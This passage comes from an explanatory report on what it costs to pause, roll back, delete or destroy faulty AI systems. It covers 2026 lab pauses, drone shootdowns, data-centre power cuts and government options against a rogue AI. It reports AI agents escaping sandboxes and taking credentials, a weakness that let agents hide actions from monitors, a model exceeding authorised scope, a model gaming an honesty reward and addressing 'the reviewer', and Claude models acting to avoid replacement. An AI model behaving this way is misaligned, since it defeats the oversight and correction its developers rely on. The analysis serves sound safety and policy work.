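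People also disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, a short voluntary pause would have harmed the company far less than 18 days offline. But nobody can check the government side's account of what the government would have done.

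### What customers and Anthropic lost

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen halfway through a task, and that companies rushed to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Forrester thinks it unlikely that large companies suffered much, because the model was three days old and most of them had not yet built it into anything. Both accounts can be true, since the shutdown disrupted early adopters while slower organisations did not yet depend on the model. Shutting down a model that had been on sale for a year would have disrupted far more customers.

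Small firms are probably the most exposed. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security argues that large companies can afford a wide range of models, whereas smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that workflows could break overnight. Both work for security vendors, which benefit when customers worry about this, but an example with invented figures supports them. A firm pays $3,000 a month for a model that its ten programmers rely on. If the model is withdrawn and each programmer loses a day's work, worth $500, the firm loses $5,000. If it then stops paying for 18 days, the supplier loses $1,800. The supplier's lost revenue can therefore be a poor measure of the harm, even when the customer finds a replacement the next morning.

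Subscribers also lost part of a promotion. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June, but the model became unavailable on 12 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic then extended the offer to 12 July.

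Anthropic gave no figure for its losses in its statements on the withdrawal. It may have lost little revenue, because its other models stayed on sale and many people were using Fable 5 as part of a plan they already paid for. The cost of its commitments to the government may last longer. Anthropic promised earlier access to new models, technical staff to work alongside official evaluators, dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation", but did not say how much any of these would cost. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new bypasses.

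Bove identifies a lower valuation as another possible cost. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and investors now had to consider that the government might switch off its models again. The company's funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion, so even a 1 per cent discount for that risk would be $9.65 billion, far more than any plausible loss of sales in 18 days. There is no sign that investors applied such a discount, and Bove still put Anthropic's value at roughly $1 trillion on the day Fable 5 returned.

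### The pauses after the agents' break-ins

The pauses of summer and autumn 2026 had different costs. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training and testing, mostly of unreleased models, and continued to sell their other models.

| Company and start | What it stopped | Disclosed length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by workload; many were still paused on 18 August |
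| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

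OpenAI began on 20 July by shutting down the container service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. (A container packages a program with everything it needs to run.) Engineers then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. When the company announced its two-week training pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) says this run restarted on 28 August. Fortune (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

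OpenAI described the effect on its work without giving figures. In July, it wrote that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The Hugging Face incident accounts for only part of this, since OpenAI says it also slowed down because of early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

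The September pause followed the escape that OpenAI's monitors had flagged within 15 minutes. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

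OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The company also revealed that attackers could have run their own code by exploiting a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's maintainers have released corrected versions. People who never use an OpenAI product benefit from that fix, so counting only the idle chips overstates the net cost of the pause.

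Outsiders have had little chance to judge whether 11 days was enough. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

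*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what people had authorised it to do. This is the clearest example of a delayed release among these cases. The cost of the delay depends on how many customers would have paid more for the new model than they already pay for existing ones, which only OpenAI could estimate.

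### Anthropic's halted tests and reassigned engineers

Anthropic had incidents of its own. On 30 July it reported that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions, because an outside company's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's trials. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

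Developers run cyber evaluations to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. While these evaluations are halted, the company must either hold the model back or release it knowing less about it, a choice it doesn't face when it halts training.

The best-known figure from this period is the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both date the effort to early April, so it was not a response to the July incidents, although Axios mentions it alongside the summer's pauses. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Researchers also moved over from training, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work,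 and most had done so by early summer. The episode therefore shows what prevention costs, though it did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic admits that the work overlooked evaluations, particularly those that other companies run.

In April the company also froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for roughly a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Freezing changes to the environments is much less disruptive than stopping all the training that uses them.

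### Putting rough sums on the pauses

Neither company gave a dollar figure for these pauses in its announcements, so any total is an estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, who estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that one very large training run would need at least 200,000. If OpenAI's two-week pause idled 200,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, the computing was worth about $134 million. Eleven days in September would add about $106 million.

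These figures could easily be wrong by a large factor. OpenAI has probably bought many more chips since then, which would raise the cost. But its customers were still using its products, and it could have given them some of the idle capacity, which would lower it.

The cost of the reassigned engineers is easier to estimate. If each of the 150 costs Anthropic $500,000 a year, which is a guess, and they were away for three months on average, their pay for that time was about $19 million. On these assumptions, reassigning them cost about as much as idling 100,000 chips for four days. The features they would have built might be worth much more or much less than their pay.

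### When going back is cheap

The rollback of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 cost very little by comparison. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT for most users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

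ChatGPT remained available throughout, so OpenAI lost little or no revenue from an interruption. OpenAI still had a working earlier version, and three days was too short for many customers to build anything that depended on the new one. It could also remove the update without first understanding why it flattered people. At Hugging Face, the agents had taken credentials and copied code, which returning to an earlier version of a model could not undo.

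Anthropic did a similar rollback during training. In February 2026 it noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was adding notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour appeared, changed the environments, and lost three days of training. If it had noticed a month later, it would have had to choose between discarding a month's work and trying to remove the behaviour with more training. Frequent checks during training reduce the amount of work a developer loses in a rollback.

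Both rollbacks were cheap because the fault was in the model and the company still had a version without it. The summer's pauses were expensive partly because the companies also had to rebuild the environments around their models, which delayed each run until its environment was ready.

### Does commercial pressure delay the decision?

Many critics of the industry argue that companies stop too late because stopping costs them money. The earlier rule, to stop when the probability of a true alarm times the harm averted exceeds the cost (p × H > C), can make the argument precise. A company that considers only its own interests counts just the share of the harm that it will have to pay for. Call that share s. It stops when

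p × s × H > C

Suppose a shutdown would cost $14.4 million and prevent a possible $100 million of harm. If all of the harm is counted, the shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of that harm exceeds 14.4 per cent. A company that would bear only a quarter of the harm, and counts only that share, would wait until the probability exceeds 57.6 per cent. Gathering enough evidence to reach that level takes time, and the damage may continue meanwhile.

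Competition strengthens the effect. If the company would also lose $20 million from customers moving to a rival during the stop, C rises to $34.4 million. That is more than the $25 million of harm the company would bear, so on financial grounds alone it should keep the system running even if it is certain that the alarm is true. But most of the $20 million is not a loss to society, because the rival gains it. If every company paused at once, the $20 million would no longer count towards C.

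Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits this reasoning. The company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news outlet Semafor, reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), from the personal blog gu-log, observes that no other laboratory had promised to stop training, and that Anthropic replaced firm thresholds with public goals. In August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, which would reduce the penalty for stopping alone.

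The change shows that Anthropic regards a unilateral pause as too expensive in some circumstances, but nobody has pointed to a particular system that it left running because of the weaker promise. Stops can also be late for other reasons. Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop even though it was losing its own money (s was close to 1). OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue on 27 June although a halt would only have delayed an internal test. In both cases people misjudged the danger or had no procedure, which is enough to explain the delay without any commercial motive.

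The GPT-4o update is better evidence of a commercial influence. Before its release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval matters to any business, and a flattering model will tend to win it. But the decision was about whether to release the update, and OpenAI reversed it within days of seeing the result.

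But the same companies did pause in 2026. OpenAI cites its August pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. According to tbreak, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but thought the follow-through mattered.

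Neff's criticism is partly justified for the August pause, which came after an attack had already embarrassed the company and which left its products on sale. It is less justified for the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which put future sales at risk because of an internal test, when no attack on an outsider by that model had been reported. Anthropic's rollback in February and its freeze in April also came before any public incident had forced it to act. So commercial pressure does not always prevent a timely stop, at least when a company can stop part of its work and keep selling.

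There is much less evidence about withdrawing an established, profitable model that has no good substitute. OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o with its predecessor overnight, and GPT-6.1 Astra had no public customers to lose. Anthropic declined when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5, and withdrew it only under a legal order. Anthropic may have been right that the danger was small, but its refusal does not show how much evidence a company would want before withdrawing such a model by choice.

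## Destroying a system to end the fault

Isolation works on most systems because they can do little harm once people have cut them off. It does not help with an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link, because isolation is the fault. The aircraft keeps flying, with fuel and perhaps weapons on board. If its operators cannot restore the link, they can only let it come down by itself or shoot it down. Armed forces have faced this choice several times. Their aircraft were not AI agents in the modern sense, but the shootdowns are the best-documented cases of people destroying a machine because they could no longer control it.

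### Three aircraft attacked by their own side

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched a pilotless Hellcat fighter plane from Point Mugu, on the Californian coast, as a target for missile tests over the Pacific. It stopped responding to its controllers and turned towards Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*, either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft had probably failed. The Navy called for help, and the Air Force sent two Scorpion jets from a nearby base.

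The jets' automatic firing system then failed too and would not launch the rockets. The Air Force had removed the gun sights after fitting that system, so the crews had to aim by eye. They fired 208 unguided rockets without bringing the drone down. In Palmdale, shrapnel flew through a woman's front window, bounced off the ceiling and ended up in a cupboard. Brush fires burned 1,000 acres and came within 300 feet of an explosives plant, and the Santa Barbara Independent reports that 500 firefighters needed two days to put them out. A Los Angeles Times report the day after the incident (1956) called it a miracle that nobody was hurt. The drone eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, cutting some power lines on the way down.

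The Navy lost almost nothing of value, since Cougar News describes the Hellcat as an obsolete wartime fighter on its final mission. Nearly all the damage came from the attempt to destroy it. The Air Force officers could not know where it would come down, and it had twice turned towards a city, so their decision to fire is easier to fault in hindsight. But the aircraft would crash in only one place, while every rocket that missed also came down somewhere. Trying to destroy a system is worthwhile only if the harm this would avert, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the harm the attempt will do. Here the chance of success was poor because the rockets were unguided and fired without sights.

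The U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday* describes the drone as "operating autonomously, just not by design". Its engineers had designed it to obey radio commands, but it kept flying without them.

On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force shot down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers, a large armed drone that a crew flies remotely, as it headed for Tajikistan. During a combat mission over Afghanistan, the crew had lost "positive control", which Harwood defines in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Air Force did not know why this had happened. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* did not say who gave the order to fire, but said it came only "after exhausting all options" for regaining control.

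An F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that knocked out the engine of an errant MQ-9 Reaper drone in Afghanistan. The controller regained control at the last minute and deliberately flew the drone into a remote mountainside, according to *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article relaying a New York Times report on leaked military documents. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property. The drone was probably worth more than $10 million, since the Air Force then quoted about $53.5 million for four Reapers with their sensors.

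The commanders could keep trying to restore the link until the drone reached the border. While it was over empty Afghan mountains, they could destroy it without harming anyone. If they had waited longer, an armed American aircraft would have crossed into another country, where shooting it down would also have been a diplomatic problem.

Russia seems to have waited too long in a similar situation. On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik drones near Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian-held town in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a stealthy jet about the size of a fighter, and Russia had built only a handful. Russia gave no public explanation, so it is unclear who ordered the shooting. Most analysts concluded that the operators had lost control and that the Russian military wanted to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands.

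If so, the missile only partly achieved its purpose, because the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground, where Ukrainian specialists collected and studied it. No reliable price for the S-70 is public, but losing a rare prototype and some of its secrets probably mattered more than the money. Shooting the S-70 down earlier, over Russian-held ground, would have protected the secrets but left the operators less time to recover the link. Russia intends the S-70 to fly partly by itself alongside crewed fighters, though nobody outside the Russian military knows how much of its autonomy was in use that day.

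In 2009 and 2024, the operators had no working link to the aircraft, and waiting would have let it reach somewhere it must not go. The operators of an AI model in a data centre usually still control the building, the network and the electricity, so they rarely need to destroy anything.

### What an emergency power-off cuts

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off, usually a covered button near the door. It disconnects the equipment from the mains and the backup batteries, and normally shuts down the cooling as well. Its main purpose is to protect people, such as firefighters, from electric shock. An emergency power-off stops the computers themselves, unlike the grid disconnections in Virginia.

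Cutting the power erases everything in the computers' working memory. A training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, which came to $1.2 million in the earlier example of 100,000 chips. Damage to the hardware could cost more. Most servers survive a sudden loss of power, but a few may fail when it goes off or comes back. If the chips are in 12,500 servers worth $300,000 each, and 1 per cent of the servers are beyond repair, the company loses $37.5 million. That failure rate is invented and may well be too high, but the example suggests that an operator deciding whether to cut the power should worry more about hardware failures, such as those of old power supplies, than about lost training.

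AI companies do not usually publish what cutting the power to a system costs them, so the better figures come from ordinary data centres. In May 2017, an engineer disconnected the power at a British Airways data centre near Heathrow. The failure disrupted the journeys of about 75,000 passengers, and the airline's parent company initially put the cost at around £80 million, much of it compensation. The company said that most of the damage to equipment happened when the power came back in an uncontrolled way. A plan for cutting the power therefore also needs to cover how to restore it one section at a time.

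Passengers bore much of the harm from that failure, and cutting power to a shared data centre spreads the harm further. If a faulty model runs in the same room as a hospital's booking system, the power-off button stops both. Disconnecting only the model's servers from the network keeps the booking system running and is quicker to reverse. Cutting the power is the better choice when the servers no longer respond to commands, when the network controls may be compromised, or when there is a fire.

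Some sites cannot cut their power quickly. In March 2021, a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French hosting company OVHcloud. The local fire service reported that cutting the electricity took nearly three hours, partly because the site had no external cut-off. The fire took about 3.6 million websites offline, and some customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the same building. OVHcloud put its costs at roughly €105 million. The fire was an accident unrelated to AI, but it is a fair guide to the side effects of destroying a data centre that many customers share.

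### What destroying the machines would add

No one is known to have destroyed a frontier data centre to stop a model, and the price alone would discourage it. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis contained 200,000 AI chips and that its hardware had cost about $7 billion. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving all the chips idle costs $9.6 million a day, so the owner could keep the cluster switched off for about two years before the lost computing time was worth as much as the hardware.

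Destroying the machines makes sense only if people doubt that they can keep them switched off or rid them of harmful code. In 2023, for example, after attackers broke into email security devices made by Barracuda Networks, the company told affected customers to replace the devices even if they had installed the patch. An AI agent with deep access to a server might likewise leave code in the firmware, low-level software that survives erasing the disks. Replacing a few dozen suspect servers would then be a reasonable precaution, though far less drastic than destroying a building, and engineers can often reinstall the firmware instead.

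The more basic objection is that destroying the machines may not destroy the model, because it can be copied elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars at most. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. If one were demolished, the others would keep running, and any copies on backup disks or in a thief's possession would survive even if all of them were demolished.

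Destroying chips reduces the capacity to run the model. Someone with a copy of the model on a portable drive needs expensive hardware to run it, and training a successor takes far more. Destruction is therefore better at limiting the amount of AI activity than at eliminating a particular model. To stop a model that has copied itself, people would have to find the copies, and they could then usually switch off or erase the machines without destroying them.

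### Deleting a model or locking it away

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage instead of deleting them. Deleting a checkpoint prevents anyone from stealing it or loading it by mistake. Keeping it in restricted storage preserves the option of using or studying it, but someone has to guard it for as long as it exists.

The choice resembles the earlier decision about when to stop. Let q be the probability that a locked copy eventually escapes or that someone misuses it, K the harm this would do, and V the value of keeping the copy. Deletion is the better choice when

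q × K > V

The cost of retraining is the obvious part of V, but it is easy to overestimate. Training a large model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, at the usual $2 per chip-hour, would cost $432 million. A developer rarely needs to repeat the whole run, because it can usually roll back to a clean checkpoint. If that checkpoint is ten days older than the faulty one, repeating the lost training would cost $48 million. If the developer sees only a 10 per cent chance that it will ever want those ten days of training back, even with the fault, keeping the faulty copy for this reason is worth $4.8 million.

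Deleting a model also destroys evidence, which may be the greater loss. Logs and transcripts survive, but a transcript records only what the model did on one occasion. If the model is kept, investigators can repeat the task with one condition changed, check whether the behaviour depended on the impossible tasks, and test whether a new monitor would catch it. They can also look for the same fault in related models that are still in use. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop a system.

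Suppose the evidence is worth $20 million, so V is about $25 million, and an escaped copy would do $10 billion of damage. Deletion is then the better choice if q is above 0.25 per cent. A developer that has just discovered intruders, or its own agents, in its network could hardly be sure that q is that low.

The weak point of this argument is K, which should include only the harm that deletion prevents. If the developer sells a similar model and stores its weights on ordinary servers, a thief can steal those instead, so deleting the locked copy prevents little harm. If another copy of the faulty model has already escaped, deletion prevents almost no harm. The case for deletion is strongest when the model is much more dangerous than anything else a thief could get and the developer is confident it has found every copy.

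Even then, deletion can usually wait until the investigation is over. A sensible procedure would be to lock the model away at once in storage disconnected from every network, and set a date by which a named person must either justify keeping it or delete it. The only drawback of waiting is the risk of theft, whereas deleting the model on the first day might destroy the means of finding out what went wrong. The exception is a developer that cannot secure even one disconnected copy.

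Routine deletion might also make models more likely to hide faults or resist a stop, if they learn from published accounts that developers delete faulty models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It had found that Claude models facing replacement in fictional test scenarios sometimes behaved badly, apparently to avoid it. The risk from routine deletion is speculative, and a promise to preserve a model may not change its behaviour at all. But storing a few terabytes costs a developer little, so the promise has little downside as long as the storage is secure.

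### The order against Everalbum

Regulators have already made companies delete models, though for reasons other than malfunction. The Californian company Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum had misled many users about whether it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had kept photos it told users it would delete when they closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses.

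In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, and it made the order final that May. The company paid no fine, but it had to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the face data of users who had not given express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with the users' biometric data. It had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

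The FTC objected to how the company had obtained the data, and nobody claimed that the face-recognition models had malfunctioned. The order is therefore a precedent for an agency's power to have a model destroyed, but it does not establish when a dangerous fault would justify doing so. It also came from a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

As the Everalbum case shows, deletion stops a company from returning to a model, which locking alone does not. If Everalbum had been allowed to store its models, it would have kept an asset it had gained by deception and could have used them again when attention faded. A similar argument applies to a faulty model if the danger lies partly with its owner. A company short of money might persuade itself after a year that it has solved the problem. A regulator that doubts the company's restraint could order deletion or, if investigators still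 need the model, have an independent body hold the only key.

The weakness of this remedy is that deletion is hard to prove. The FTC relied on a sworn statement, which makes lying a crime but does not reveal a copy the company has forgotten. That may be acceptable for a face recognition model, since a stray copy would do limited harm. For a model that can break into other companies' servers, a regulator would want to inspect the storage systems and access logs, and would still not be certain that every copy was gone.

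### Last-resort proposals for governments

A few researchers have considered what governments could do if a dangerous AI system escaped its developer. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, regard shutting down a system confined to data centres as fairly straightforward, and see no technological hurdle to controls there, such as kill switches for chips. They find that not even working prototypes exist for monitoring or restricting consumer computers. A system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could.

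For that situation, the paper suggests further research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using cyber weapons on a large scale. It does not describe the damage these measures would do, and acknowledges only general drawbacks of restricting AI, such as a large expansion of government authority and delays to some benefits. This is a serious omission even in an initial list, because switching off parts of the grid would also cut electricity to homes, hospitals and water pumps.

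Vermeer (2025) discusses the damage much more openly. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, he considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI system that has spread across the globe and threatens a catastrophe.

| Last resort | Main doubt about whether it would work | Collateral damage the source admits |
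|---|---|---|
| Switching off parts of the grid, pulse weapons or cyber weapons (Barnett and colleagues) | Feasibility unclear | None named for these measures |
| Nuclear explosions in space that produce an electromagnetic pulse (Vermeer) | Buildings and surge protection may shield the computers | Massive damage to power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet (Vermeer) | The network has too many alternative routes | Massive economic harm; disruption of finance, public safety and industrial controls |
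| Releasing AI tools to crowd out or hunt down the rogue system (Vermeer) | The tools do not exist and might lose the contest | Loss of control over the tools; new weaknesses that the rogue system could exploit |

An electromagnetic pulse is the most destructive option, and it might damage power lines across a continent without disabling the computers it was meant to destroy. At its peak, the field would be about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire 1 centimetre long and possibly destroy the electronics attached to it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would reduce the voltage in the same wire to 50 volts. Large data centres are often built in a similar way.

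The attack would also take many warheads. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a field above 75 per cent of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. To other nuclear powers, this would look like a first strike. Vermeer adds that the attack would have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, which nobody could establish beforehand. The rocket crews over California had the same problem on a much smaller scale, because their rockets were more dangerous to the people below than to the target.

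Shutting down the internet would at best contain the system. The most practical method would be to disable the root servers, which sit at the top of the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would work for about another day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the physical network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. People would then have to find and remove every copy of the system without the internet to coordinate their work.

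The tools in the last row would do less damage to infrastructure. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and the other would search for the system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work, but he concedes that the second kind might need as much independence as its target, which would risk creating the same problem again. A kill switch in the first kind would help people remove it afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use the switch.

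Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable, and puts more weight on prevention and on plans that countries agree before a crisis. He suggests that if authorities know which machines are involved, cutting the power to a group of data centres, or even a region, would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. This depends on knowing where the system is running and who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need. Chip registers and traceable network addresses would let a government switch off one building instead of a country.

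## The people who intervene and what it costs them

Most plans for regaining control rely on a person, such as a pilot, a test driver or an engineer on call, to take over when the automation fails. For nearly all of the working day, that person doesn't have to intervene. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this is poor preparation for an emergency. She was writing about chemical plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any system that people only supervise.

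### Why watching a machine is poor preparation

Operators' attention fails first. Citing earlier laboratory studies, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that automatic alarms have to detect problems, which leaves nobody to notice when the alarms stop working.

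Operators' skills also fade without use, including their knowledge of how to diagnose faults. An experienced operator settles a process quickly with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

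The person who takes over also lacks context. Bainbridge observes that operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm must act without that preparation. She adds that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the least practice.

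Later experiments with automated cars measured how long drivers take to regain control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they had been holding a device such as a phone. But when Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over in their own time, the slowest needed about 26 seconds. Drivers also take hold of the wheel before they can steer steadily again, which Merat and colleagues (2014) found took 35 to 40 seconds.

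Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of them hit it even though they were looking at it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Many of those who crashed had apparently come to expect the car to handle the obstacle.

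These experiments measure driving, so their figures do not apply directly to an engineer who supervises an AI agent. The engineer may have minutes to respond, but needs more context than a driver, who can see the road.

### What Boeing expected of the 737 MAX's pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX, which used conventional automation rather than AI, is the best-investigated case of a design that relied on a person to intervene. Two of these airliners crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

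The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely steep reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. Pilots could counter this by trimming, which means moving the stabiliser with electric switches. But if the false reading continued, MCAS would start again five seconds after they stopped trimming.

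Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement because a trim wheel spun in the cockpit, the aircraft's path changed or the control column became harder to hold. If the movement continued, they were to follow an existing emergency procedure. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) lists the steps. Pilots were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, turn off the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches, and trim by hand.

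According to Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in a report by its Democratic staff, says federal guidelines assume four seconds. It also reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about this result, and the rules did not require it to.

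Boeing assumed pilots would step in, so it rated the fault as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT found that this rating allowed the company to rely on a single sensor. A more severe rating should have led Boeing to reconsider relying on only one.

The cockpit was also much more confusing than the tests had been. In its simulator trials, Boeing moved the stabiliser but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On flight 610 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall ran from just after take-off, and the pilots also got warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. KNKT notes that the noise may have kept the pilots from hearing the trim wheel. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts an electric nose-down command, but Boeing had designed the system so that this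 did not work while MCAS was operating. Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed.

| Flight | What the crew knew | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Engineers had just replaced a sensor | Turned off the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times with the motor on | 189 people died |
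| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | The instructions issued after the first crash | Turned off the motor but could not trim by hand | 157 people died |

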